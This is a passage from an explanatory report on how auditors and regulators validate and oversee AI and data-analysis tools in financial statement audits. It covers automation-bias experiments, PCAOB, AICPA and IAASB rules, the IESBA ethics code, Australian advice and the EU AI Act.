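In both examples the firm relies on people to notice problems, most heavily with the minutes. The closest large experiment to this kind of checking is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers, who were not auditors, checked suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves, including deliberate errors, but told participants that the figures came from an AI.

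Participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

At these rates, someone checking the earlier tool, which gave 10 wrong outputs in 100, would miss about 2 errors if all 10 were confused digits and about 7 if all 10 were conceptual. Whether a contract contains distinct promises is a conceptual question. Auditors know much more about accounting than the participants knew about emissions, so they would probably do better than 31%. But four of the seven suggestions used to measure performance were wrong. An auditor checking a good tool will see far fewer errors, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare.

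Extra work also discouraged people from reporting errors. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure, and they accepted more wrong figures than participants who only had to reject it. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which supports the FRC's emphasis on professional scepticism but does not show that training can make people more sceptical.

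Professional expertise may not remove automation bias. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score and told them that either a person or an AI had awarded it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from an AI.

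Reviewers may also check a tool's output less carefully if they believe the tool is accurate. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment with briefs from an AI drafter that had an error rate of 30%. When reviewers were told the true rate, every review included at least one check of the source. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. The experiment tests a theory about checking effort and does not measure how human auditors behave, but it suggests that a firm could weaken its review by telling staff how well a tool did in certification.

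Research on auditors points partly the other way. An article from the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted sound advice from specialists when it relied heavily on AI. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, cites earlier findings that auditors give contradictory evidence less weight when it comes from an AI than from a human specialist. The paper itself proposes two experiments with auditors but has no results yet.

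These findings may be compatible. Accepting a summary that looks right is easy, while acting on evidence that contradicts a client's figures means more work and an awkward conversation. Auditors might therefore trust AI output too much when it shows no problem and too little when it shows one, and either mistake could leave a misstatement in the accounts. No experiment cited here tests this explanation directly.

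Businesses often use generative AI output without checking all of it. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a published KPMG report pointed accurately to real sources. The Deloitte and KPMG reports were not audits, and audit files go through more formal review.

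An audit firm could test how well its reviewers catch a tool's errors before deciding how many errors to tolerate. The FRC describes limited releases in which a few teams try a tool before full certification, often while also performing the traditional procedure in full. During such a release, the firm could plant different kinds of error in the tool's output and count how many of each kind the reviewers catch. Planted errors are an imperfect test, but they would show the firm which errors its reviewers tend to miss. The traditional procedure, where teams also perform it in full, would still protect the audit.

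## United States rules for technology-assisted audit analysis

US rules on analytical software deal mainly with the data that auditors put into a tool and the work they do on its results. The PCAOB set out these duties in June 2024, when it amended its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responding to the risks of material misstatement (AS 2301). The SEC approved the changes that August. According to the PCAOB, they apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The first full fiscal years covered are only now ending, so PCAOB inspectors have probably not reviewed any of those audits yet.

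The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) covers "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools. A tool is specialised software that examines, sorts, filters or analyses transactions, or a spreadsheet built to do the same. The PCAOB allows such analysis but does not require it. An investor group suggested making certain tools compulsory, and the PCAOB replied that this was outside the project's scope.

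The PCAOB adopted the amendments partly because it was unclear what the rules allowed. The existing standards dated from 2010 and contained little about data analysis. In one survey that the PCAOB cites, auditors were cautious about using data analysis because no rule explicitly covered it. In a Canadian survey, however, auditors seldom named regulation as an obstacle.

### Which analyses count as tests of details

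Auditors test figures for misstatements in two main ways. A test of details examines items in an account, such as the date, amount or contract terms of a sale. A substantive analytical procedure compares a recorded figure with the figure the auditor would expect. An auditor might, for instance, compare a hotel's revenue with the number of occupied rooms multiplied by the average room price. For significant risks of misstatement, which include all fraud risks, US auditors must perform tests of details and cannot rely on analytical procedures alone.

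The software that auditors often call "data analytics" can perform a test of details, though some auditors were unsure of this. The new paragraph AS 2301.48 requires the auditor to apply a procedure suited to the audit objective to each item selected for testing. Software that compares every invoice with its shipping record could meet this requirement. An anomaly score probably could not by itself, because an unusual journal entry is not necessarily wrong, but the score can help the auditor decide which entries to test.

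Several commenters, mostly audit firms, objected to how the PCAOB distinguished tests of details from analytical procedures. Software can now calculate an expected amount for every sale and compare the sum with the recorded total, a procedure that has features of both. Some commenters wanted the PCAOB to focus on the evidence a procedure produces, whatever its category. The PCAOB dropped a proposed comparison of the two categories but kept the categories. Its research had not found an analytical procedure that would be sufficient on its own to address a significant risk, and commenters had not provided an example of one.

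One analysis can also serve several purposes. In the PCAOB's example, software analyses a company's purchasing records to see how much the company paid new suppliers, which may reveal a new risk. It also matches approved orders to invoices and payments to test whether the recorded expenses are genuine. Under AS 1105.14 as amended, an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose should achieve each objective. The audit file should show what each objective was and how the auditor achieved it.

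The second purpose usually requires better data. A rough analysis may be enough to suggest that payments to new suppliers deserve attention, but a test of those payments needs more persuasive evidence. The PCAOB first proposed that auditors design the procedure for every purpose in advance, but it removed that wording after commenters pointed out that data analysis often produces useful, unplanned evidence.

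### Electronic evidence that the company could have changed

A customer's order is useful evidence of a sale because it comes from outside the company. But if the auditor gets the order from the company's computer system, somebody at the company may have changed it. The new paragraph AS 1105.10A addresses this risk for orders, bank data, shipping documents and other outside information that a company gives its auditor electronically.

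The auditor must first understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information or test the company's controls over it. To test the information directly, the auditor can compare it with the original or with a copy obtained from the outside source. Some changes are harmless, such as converting European dates to the American format, provided the audit tool reads the new dates correctly. An altered amount or a deleted customer could make the evidence unreliable.

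The relevant controls may include IT general controls, such as limits on who can change programs and data, and automated application controls, such as a program that rejects an invoice with no matching order. Several commenters thought the proposal required auditors to test these controls and find them effective before using any electronic information. One noted that some smaller companies might have no controls that an auditor could test. The PCAOB replied that it had not intended this and rewrote .10A to make clear that auditors could test the information instead.

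Audit firms still found the paragraph unclear. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, asked the PCAOB to defer the effective date while it provided written guidance or clearer wording (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025).

The PCAOB kept the rule's effective date but relaxed its enforcement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may not need a separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information enough to make it unreliable. The auditor judges this from the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work. If the auditor reaches that conclusion, the PCAOB will not treat the missing test as a breach.

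The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) followed in October. Its three examples present the views of PCAOB staff, and the board has not formally approved them.

| Audit work | Assessed risk | Information from the company | Separate test under .10A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a selection of small operating expenses from many unrelated suppliers | Lower | Suppliers' PDF invoices, which the company stores unchanged | Not needed, because harmful changes are no more than a remote possibility |
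| Comparing all settled sales with customers' payments | Moderate, with no fraud risk identified | Bank data, which the company's system converts to another format | Needed: compare a selection with bank statements, or test the controls |
| Recalculating income tax | Lower | A file of tax rates that staff entered by hand | Not needed, because the auditor already compares the rates with tax authorities' websites |

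The policy saves work where an individual document matters little, as in the expenses example. It also makes the test depend partly on the auditor's assessment of risk, so an auditor who underestimates the chance of fraud may skip the comparison that would have revealed an altered document.

### Matching every sale to an order and a payment

To illustrate how the duties fit together, suppose a manufacturer records 200,000 sales in a year, and its auditors treat misstatements of $3 million or more as material. Their software compares every revenue entry with a customer order and payment. It matches 180,000 entries to both, leaving 20,000 exceptions.

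AS 2301.49 requires auditors to investigate exceptions and determine whether they indicate, individually or together, misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB does not say how many exceptions auditors must examine or what work they must do. Auditors can group exceptions that have a common cause, but grouping unrelated exceptions may be inappropriate.

| Exceptions | Entries | What the auditors do | What they find |
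|---|---|---|---|
| Payment differs from the invoice | 3,000 | Check the currencies, exchange rates, contract terms and accounting | Exchange rates explain the differences, and the company accounted for them correctly |
| Order found but no payment by year-end | 16,960 | Look for later payments, check carriers' delivery records and write to selected customers | The sales are genuine |
| No order found | 40 | Examine each entry and its delivery record | The company delivered the goods in January but recorded $3.6 million of revenue in December |

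The 3,000 payment differences are good candidates for grouping, and the PCAOB uses a similar example. But the auditors need evidence that exchange rates explain the whole group. Commenters asked whether auditors could sample exceptions or had to test them all. The PCAOB gave no general answer and left the method to the auditor, as long as the evidence is sufficient for the purpose of the test.

False sales are more likely to be among the unpaid sales than among the matched entries, because an invented customer will never pay. Most of the unpaid sales are probably just awaiting payment, but a manager's assurance that the customers are late is not sufficient evidence of that. The staff's revenue example covers only settled sales, so its comparison with payments would not test the unpaid ones.

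The last group is tiny but contains a material misstatement. It may also reveal a weakness in the company's controls, because someone was able to record 40 sales without orders. Since the auditors now know that the company recorded some sales too early, they may need to change their plans for auditing the rest of the revenue.

That includes the 180,000 matched entries. Suppose a customer orders and pays for a machine in December, but the company delivers it in January. The software will match the sale to the order and the payment, even if the revenue belongs in the following year. The auditors would need delivery dates to detect the error. A search that starts from recorded sales also cannot find a sale the company left out of its ledger.

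Matching provides evidence that the recorded sales took place, but only if the orders and payments are reliable. An employee who can record a false sale may also be able to add a false order and payment to the files given to the auditors, and the software would then match all three. The auditors could address this under .10A by comparing a selection of payments with reliable bank statements, as in the staff's example, and a selection of orders with the customers' original versions.

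Commenters asked the PCAOB whether a perfect match across an entire population would be enough evidence. It declined to say, because the answer depends on the circumstances. But it said that an auditor who matches a company's own records of quantities invoiced and shipped may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and payments. An auditor may therefore still need a sample after a tool has tested every sale. This position is sensible, but it leaves unclear how much of their older testing firms can replace with software.

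The number of exceptions also depends on how the auditors set up the match. If they ignored differences of less than 5% between invoices and payments, most of the 3,000 exchange-rate exceptions might disappear. But for every $100 million of paid sales, differences just under that limit could total nearly $5 million, well above the amount these auditors consider material. Two commenters asked how the rules apply when auditors modify an analysis after completing it. The PCAOB did not specifically answer this in its discussion of the new paragraphs, so a prudent auditor would record both versions and the reason for the change.

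### The items that a detector does not flag

In the revenue example, the software tests every entry. An anomaly detector usually picks out certain items instead, and the auditor tests only those. AS 2301.50 then requires the auditor to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items in the account contain a material misstatement. If there is, the auditor must perform further tests that address that risk.

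The amendments come closest to a rule about recall where they require the auditor to judge the risk remaining in untested entries. An auditor who tests only the 50 highest-scoring entries in a revenue account cannot assume that the others are correct because their scores are low. But the auditor does not have to measure the tool's detection rate.

Tests with planted errors would better inform that judgement. If a firm knows that its detector often misses inflated sales to regular customers, its auditors can test those sales separately. The PCAOB describes paragraph .50 as a reminder of existing duties, so auditors should not regard this work as an extra burden on new technology.

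### AI and the firm's responsibility for its tools

The PCAOB says the amendments do not specifically address AI or how firms use their quality control systems to decide whether a tool is appropriate. An auditor who uses machine learning must still meet the requirements on evidence and exceptions, but the amendments set no separate requirements for training data, model choice, bias or explanations.

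AI tools were a small share of the tools large US firms reported when the PCAOB drafted the amendments. In 2023, six US firms belonging to global networks reported an average of about 18 data-analysis tools each, up from 13 in 2018. Less than 7% of the tools used AI, blockchain or software that automates routine steps. All six firms had tools for selecting journal entries. The firms had developed about three-quarters of their tools themselves, so the PCAOB's figures mostly describe software that no outside buyer could evaluate. AI use has almost certainly grown since 2023.

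Svetlana Gadzhieva writes in an article for CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, that firms assume existing standards permit them to use AI if they validate it properly. The PCAOB has not offered formal protection to firms that rely on this assumption. No rule prohibits a US firm from using an AI detector, but the firm may have to defend both its choice of tool and the resulting audit evidence.

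QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on firms' quality control systems, addresses part of this gap. The SEC approved it in September 2024, and the PCAOB later postponed its effective date by a year to 15 December 2026. Until then, older interim standards apply. The PCAOB cites paragraphs .44h, .47h and .51 on a firm's responsibilities for technological resources, which include the software its auditors use. QC 1000 takes the same broad approach as the international standard ISQM 1 and leaves decisions about particular tools to the firm.

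QC 1000 also requires firms to evaluate their quality control systems every year. A firm that let its auditors use a detector without checking that it was suitable could have to address that problem in the evaluation, even if no audit had failed. Neither QC 1000 nor the amended auditing standards sets a minimum detection rate.

The PCAOB (2026) adopted changes to QC 1000 on 9 September without moving its effective date. The changes depended on SEC approval. None of the main ones that the PCAOB listed is specifically about technology, but three could affect how firms control their tools:

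- When a firm finds a deficiency in one audit, it would have to look for similar deficiencies elsewhere only if the first could leave an auditor with insufficient evidence or the wrong overall conclusion. A detector that failed to load part of a ledger could easily meet that test, and the same fault might affect many clients.
- When deciding whether its system has a deficiency, a firm could take into account other safeguards against the same risk. Careful human review might then partly compensate for weak testing of a tool before release.
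- Firms would have to keep quality control documentation for five years instead of seven, which could limit later investigations into how a firm approved an old tool.

### What inspectors have found and what the PCAOB plans

Before adopting the amendments, the PCAOB had found that some auditors using technology-assisted analysis breached its standards, either by not properly evaluating whether information from the company was relevant and reliable or by not properly evaluating items that the analysis identified. These two problems correspond closely to the duties in .10A and AS 2301.49. The PCAOB does not say how common they were.

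Gadzhieva writes that PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms in recent inspection reports for using AI-assisted anomaly detection on journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false positives. If this is right, inspectors already expect some of the validation evidence that the amendments do not mention. But Gadzhieva names no inspection report, and no other source found confirms her account. Until someone identifies the reports, the claim is best treated as a warning about documentation.

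Firms also worry about too much scrutiny. According to Gadzhieva, a PCAOB board member warned that inspectors could demand so much documentation of AI models that AI procedures would cost more to defend than manual sampling. That could discourage a firm from using a better detector, especially if inspectors asked less about the evidence behind its older methods.

PCAOB staff also found that audit firms were using generative AI mostly for administrative and research tasks, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies, with little use in substantive testing. An advisory group to the PCAOB has made non-binding recommendations for an AI risk management framework, a standard way of organising audit documentation, an innovation laboratory and better training in technology.

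The PCAOB's 2026 plans include a research project that could lead to new rules on AI. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that the project will consider what the PCAOB may need to do about auditors' and companies' growing use of technology-based tools. The description does not mention AI but is broad enough to include it. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reported on 1 October that the PCAOB had since revised its agendas after its first public consultation on them, so the project's scope or timing may have changed.

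Future inspections may also give more attention to how firms approve tools. When the PCAOB amended QC 1000, its chair, Jim Logothetis, said the amendments would help establish a foundation for inspections focused on quality control. Inspectors might then examine a firm's testing of a detector once, at the firm level, before looking at how individual teams used it. The PCAOB has not said that it will require firms to report detection rates.

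### The AICPA practice aid

PCAOB standards apply to audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers registered with the SEC. Auditors of most other US organisations, including private companies and charities, follow standards set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The AICPA's October 2026 practice aid on AI is mainly relevant to those audits. The auditor of a public company might find it useful but could not rely on it in place of a PCAOB standard.

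The practice aid is advice and does not change the AICPA's auditing standards. An auditor who departs from it has not necessarily broken a rule, but still has to comply with the standards it covers. The AICPA's earlier answers to technical questions about automated tools have a similar status. They cover whether US auditing standards permit such tools and how auditors can analyse whole populations, and RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes them as nonauthoritative.

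The part on auditors' own tools assigns duties to the firm and the partner in charge of the audit. Bacudo reports that the firm should have quality management policies for AI tools, and that the audit team should be competent to use the tools and should plan how to use them. The partner should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. The auditor remains responsible for supervision, review and the audit opinion.

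These expectations resemble the UK system of certification, and Bacudo's account likewise mentions no required detection rate or backtest.

The other part of the practice aid concerns a company's use of AI in its financial reporting. Auditors should find out early how much the company relies on AI and distinguish AI from ordinary automation, because the risks may differ. A program that follows fixed rules should classify the same invoice the same way every time, while a language model may not. The practice aid covers risks such as poor data, faulty models, invented output, bias and results that are hard to explain.

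The AICPA plans to add more guidance on assessing misstatement risk and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI, and more questions and answers about auditors' tools. Binding rules could follow separately. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board is considering whether auditors need guidance on generative and agentic AI.

Firms that audit private companies must already follow newer quality management rules than firms that audit only listed companies. The AICPA's quality management standards took effect on 15 December 2025, a year before the effective date of QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB postpones effective date for new quality control system*. A firm that audits both kinds of company may therefore have had to set up a process for managing its audit software before QC 1000 required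 one.

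## International standards and audit regulators in other countries

Many countries base their rules for audit software on two standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sometimes with local changes. ISQM 1 covers how an audit firm manages the quality of all its work, including how it chooses and maintains technology. ISA 220 (Revised) covers how the partner and team manage quality on a single audit. The UK's version of ISQM 1 is ISQM (UK) 1. Australia's is ASQM 1, which the country's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board describes as conforming with ISQM 1. Neither international standard lists acceptable tools or sets a minimum detection rate.

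### What the firm and the audit team must do

Under ISQM 1, a firm sets quality objectives, identifies what could stop it from meeting them, responds to those risks and monitors whether its responses work. Under the objective for technology, an AI tool must be appropriate for audit work, and the firm must implement, maintain and use it appropriately. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) cites the Australian version of this objective, paragraph 32(f) of ASQM 1.

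The evidence that a firm collects therefore depends on the risks it identifies. One firm might worry that its journal detector gives low scores to frauds that look like routine postings. It could plant such entries in old ledgers before releasing the tool, and later check how the tool had scored any misstatement that was discovered. Another firm using the same detector might worry mainly about data leaks and concentrate on encryption and access controls. Both would have followed the steps of ISQM 1, but only the first would have evidence of the detector's recall, the share of misstatements it catches. An inspector could still object that the second firm had overlooked an obvious risk.

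A firm's system has to provide reasonable assurance, which AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* explains as reducing the risk of missing the objectives to an acceptably low level. The AUASB lists IT application failures among the reasons no system can offer absolute assurance. A detector missing a single fraud would not prove that the firm had breached the standard.

The IAASB's *ISA 220 (Revised)* makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for determining that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources, including technology, and uses them appropriately. The firm's certification of a tool helps the partner do this, but the partner must still consider whether the tool suits the client. For example, a detector that relies heavily on who posted each journal entry would be a poor choice for a company whose system posts nearly everything under one automated user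 name. The firm may forbid software it has not certified, or require the team to test the software's operation and security before using it.

Auditors can also misuse a suitable tool. *Addressing the Risk of Overreliance on Technology*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes an auditor who identifies a discrepancy in raw material costs but relies on a system's results instead of investigating it. IFAC suggests that firms adopt policies on how staff obtain, implement, maintain and use technology, though evidence on automation bias indicates that policies alone may have little effect.

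### Opaque tools and the firms that buy them

The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists difficulties that newer tools create for auditors who follow its standards. Some firms now use "black box" neural networks, which reach their output in ways that are hard to understand.

Smaller firms buy or license more of their tools than large firms do. Suppliers usually withhold detailed specifications to protect their intellectual property, so buyers may struggle to establish whether a tool works as intended. The IAASB has heard that leaders of smaller firms are reluctant to buy such tools because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Small firms may therefore benefit less than large ones from being allowed to use these tools, even though the same rules apply to both. The IAASB does not say how many firms have decided against buying them.

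Auditors are also unsure which software counts as "automated tools and techniques" under the standards. Some have asked whether the term covers routine Excel calculations or the platform they use to compile the audit file. A firm that interprets it very broadly could spend much of its testing budget on testing spreadsheets.

The IAASB discussed the use of AI in audits with 243 people, including auditors, regulators, investors, academics and software suppliers, at eight roundtables in the second half of 2025. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), participants thought that ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) were still a strong foundation, but they wanted help applying them to tools that are opaque, adapt over time or can give different answers to the same question.

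Participants wanted a tool to be explainable enough for its intended use, which is close to the FRC's position. They also wanted firms to be open about a tool's limitations, evaluate its output and keep checking that it works as expected. These conditions are sensible for an opaque tool, but they do not determine how persuasive its output is as audit evidence. If a detector gives 99,000 journal entries a low score and nobody can explain why, an auditor who meets all these conditions must still decide how much more work to do on those entries.

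Some firms have adopted tiered certification of tools. The IAASB does not describe the tiers, but riskier tools presumably face harder tests. Most of the six large UK firms did not do this in 2024. Firms have also adopted repeated testing, ongoing monitoring and procedures for reporting a tool's odd behaviour. The IAASB says adoption of these practices varies significantly between firms, and it has published no results from the tests.

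Participants expected AI agents to eventually coordinate whole audits, but considered human oversight non-negotiable. They also wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently. International firms have an interest in this because they may use one detector in dozens of countries and have to defend it to a different inspector in each.

### The IAASB's guides and proposed standards

In December 2025 the IAASB decided to respond with guidance instead of new requirements. It can publish guidance sooner and update it as technology changes. The introduction and first guide in the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* came out on 11 November 2026.

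| Part | Subject | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 1 | What an AI-enabled tool is, its life cycle, the duties of firms and audit teams, and how to assess risks to quality | Published November 2026 |
| Guide 2 | What the firm does before deployment | January or February 2027 |
| Guide 3 | How audit teams use and oversee the tool | April or May 2027 |
| Guide 4, in a combined edition | Monitoring after deployment and fixing problems | July or August 2027 |

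The guides add no requirements, and the IAASB may revise Guide 1 as it writes the others. Advice on how to validate a detector before release would fit best in Guide 2. Guide 4 will cover monitoring after release, where the FRC found gaps at the six large UK firms.

Guidance of this kind can still influence inspections. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* has an expert group of 17 people, including one each from the FRC, the PCAOB and the Canadian Public Accountability Board, which regulates auditors. Inspectors at these regulators may well come to expect what the guides recommend, although membership does not commit a regulator to anything. Seven of the 17 come from large audit firms or their networks, and two more from Inflo and Caseware, which sell audit software. The guides will therefore probably reflect what firms and suppliers consider practical, as the FRC's worked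 example did.

A separate IAASB project could lead to binding changes. The board has proposed revising its standards on responding to risks (ISA 330), audit evidence (ISA 500) and analytical procedures (ISA 520), partly to account for automated tools. Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks* reports that the proposals include guidance on judging when technology is appropriate. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026.

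The project's scope includes whether auditors should have to consider if an audit is possible without technology. Existing international standards do not explicitly require this. The IAASB gives the example of companies that mine or hold crypto-assets, whose auditors may need a "block explorer", a program that searches a blockchain, to verify purchases and sales. Another example is a large bank's estimate of its loan losses, which may combine complex methods with data from several IT systems. If auditors had to use technology in such cases, validation would matter more, because they might have no adequate manual procedure to fall back on.

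If software can provide more persuasive evidence than manual work, investors may start to expect auditors to use it and to catch more misstatements. But the IAASB says technology does not change the auditor's objective, which is to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. It has given the question of investors' expectations low priority and plans to gather more information.

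### The ethics code's test for relying on technology

Auditors must also follow ethical rules, many of which derive from a code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). In 2023 IESBA added a test for relying on technology. South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), included the test in its own code that November. Under IRBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), an auditor who intends to use a technology's output "shall determine whether the use is appropriate for the intended purpose".

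The same detector could be appropriate for choosing which journals to examine first but not for deciding which ones nobody needs to examine.

The code lists eight factors for the auditor to consider. The table applies them to an invented case of a small audit firm buying a tool that flags suspicious journal entries.

| Factor in the code | What the small firm might record |
|---|---|
| The activity the technology performs | The detector ranks journals by how unusual they are |
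| Expected use and extent of reliance | The team examines the top 200 and still runs its old filters |
| Ability, or access to an expert, to understand, use and explain the technology | A data specialist can explain the scores, but the supplier has not disclosed the model's design |
| Appropriate testing for the purpose | The detector ranked 31 of 40 planted errors in its top 200 |
| Prior experience, and whether others generally accept this use | Two pilots, and references from three other firms |
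| The firm's oversight of design, operation and updates | A named partner reviews every new version before release |
| Controls over access and use | Only trained staff can run the detector or change its settings |
| Suitability of the inputs | The team reconciles the journals to the ledger before loading them |

The auditor must determine whether the use is appropriate, but the factors are explanatory. The code does not specify how to weigh them, how a firm should test a tool, or what result is good enough. In the invented case, only the planted-error test provides direct evidence of detection. The references deserve much less weight because a detector can become popular without anyone measuring its recall.

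The code applies the same basic test to the work of a human expert. The auditor considers matters such as the expert's reputation and resources, and whether the expert is subject to professional standards. No professional body can discipline a software product, so the auditor has to rely more on testing and the supplier's controls.

The ethics code also limits the data a firm can use for validation. An auditor may not use a client's confidential information for the firm's own advantage without authorisation. Firms may seek permission to use such information to develop technology, and the code suggests telling the client what information the firm will use, who will use it and whether anyone could identify the client from the output. A firm that wants to test a detector on real ledgers would be wise to get this permission first, as XYZ LLP does in the FRC's example. Clients with something to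 hide seem more likely to refuse, so the test data could contain fewer real frauds than the firm's audits do.

A firm that helped design a tool may also judge it too generously. The code describes this as a possible self-review threat, a risk that people fail to evaluate their own earlier work properly. This threat applies to many tools because large firms often build their own. Under the code, how serious a threat is may depend on whether a third party has assessed the technology, how closely the firm oversees it and how well the firm trains its staff. An independent test with planted errors seems particularly helpful here because the detector's builders would not choose the errors.

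In July 2026, IESBA (2026) published staff guidance on features of new technology, such as opacity, dependence on data, autonomy and continual adaptation, that can create or increase ethical threats. IESBA says that accountants remain responsible for their judgements no matter how automated the work is. Its next technology publication will deal specifically with AI.

### Australia's advice on testing AI tools

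In Australia, the AUASB's July 2025 advice is more specific about testing. It covers software that extracts information, finds anomalies or makes recommendations to the auditor, using criteria that the software itself may change. The advice is non-authoritative. The AUASB sets standards, while the Australian Securities and Investments Commission inspects audits.

The AUASB advises firms to assess every tool centrally, whether they built it or bought it, and to clear it for specific uses on each audit. If a team modifies a tool, suitably senior partners or specialists should review the modified version. The audit partner and the firm's specialists should also review how the team used the tool and what it concluded. This takes more work on each audit than certifying a tool once, centrally, for every client.

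Auditors should check a sample of a tool's outputs for accuracy and test how it handles different circumstances. They should consider whether the data are reliable, current and unbiased, and whether the tool leaves out anything relevant. After the first year, they should also ask whether changes in the client's business, contracts or data have affected the tool. This could reveal a change like the retailer's new accounting system in the earlier example, which did not change the detector's software.

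The AUASB also suggests running a new tool alongside other procedures in its first year on an audit, and allowing time to switch to alternatives if it proves ineffective. A parallel run could provide some evidence of the tool's recall on a real ledger. If the traditional procedures find 10 misstatements and the tool flagged six of them, its recall for errors that traditional work can find is about 60%, although with only 10 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The team would learn nothing about frauds that both methods missed. Combining the results of 50 such audits would give a firm a much better estimate, but the AUASB does not ask firms to do this.

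The AUASB appears stricter than the FRC on explainability. It advises auditors to understand and review the model's logic, and says the tool should produce an "audit trail" showing the data it used and the logic it applied. The FRC accepts approximate explanations from techniques such as SHAP. A firm could argue that a saved SHAP explanation is an adequate audit trail, but an Australian reviewer might disagree. The AUASB acknowledges that understanding a black-box tool may be impracticable, but does not say whether a firm should then abandon the tool or rely on testing its output.

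The documentation should let another professional understand the tool's design, use, data, assumptions, logic and outputs, and the basis for the auditor's conclusions. Auditors may be unable to fully document the design and logic of a neural network from an outside supplier.

The AUASB applies many of the same considerations to AI that a client uses to prepare its accounts. If a supplier will not let the auditor examine the client's AI, and no other procedure can provide enough evidence, the auditor may face a limitation on scope. The auditor would then lack the evidence needed for an unqualified opinion and might have to tell investors so. An opaque audit tool is less likely to cause this problem, because the auditor can usually stop using it and test the records another way.

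The AUASB also warns that people may use AI to fabricate documents that appear to come from outside the company. An auditor might have to contact a customer or bank directly instead of relying on a PDF. A tool that flags unusual journal entries is little help in detecting a false sale with convincing paperwork, because the sale's journal entry may look ordinary.

### How four countries compare

The Australian advice covers testing in more detail than the South African rule, but the South African rule is binding. An auditor in South Africa who relied on a detector without considering whether it suited the purpose could breach the IRBA's code even if the accounts turned out to be correct. Singapore's professional body for accountants, ISCA, set out similar changes to its ethics code in *Proposed Changes to EP 100* (2023). Japan's regulator, unlike the other bodies, has commented on the performance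 of tools already in use.

| Country | Body | Form | Validation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AUASB, a standard setter | Non-authoritative advice, 2025 | Checks of outputs and different scenarios; a parallel run in the first year is worth considering |
| Japan | CPAAOB, an audit regulator | Monitoring reports | Firms use backtests, but the regulator has published no results |
| Singapore | ISCA, a professional body | Draft ethics rule, 2023 | The draft follows IESBA's technology revisions |
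| South Africa | IRBA, an audit regulator | Binding ethics rule, 2023 | Auditors must judge whether the use is appropriate; testing is one factor |

None of these bodies approves named products in the documents described here. But four countries are a small sample, and audit regulators in Canada, the Netherlands, Germany, Hong Kong and China may have published more specific findings on these tools.

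### Audit tools under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries and places extensive duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An audit firm's tool for detecting unusual journal entries would not normally count as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. That annex covers areas such as recruitment, education and policing, but does not list the audit of financial statements.

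Annex III's entry on AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness makes an exception for "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception limits only that entry and does not exempt all fraud-detection tools. A journal detector does not need it, because the detector scores a company's records and not a person's creditworthiness. The exception is more relevant to a bank that uses AI to look for forged payslips in loan applications.

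Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A company that ran the same detector on its own ledger and used the scores to appraise its bookkeepers might bring the system under that entry. An external auditor who used the scores only to select journals for testing probably would not.

The classification matters for validation because a high-risk system must come with instructions that state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If journal detectors were high-risk, suppliers would have to give customers some of the performance figures missing from the public material on MindBridge, Helix GLAD and GL.ai. Even then, a supplier might choose a flattering metric, such as overall accuracy on a ledger with very few frauds.

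These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

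## Bank rules for validating detection models

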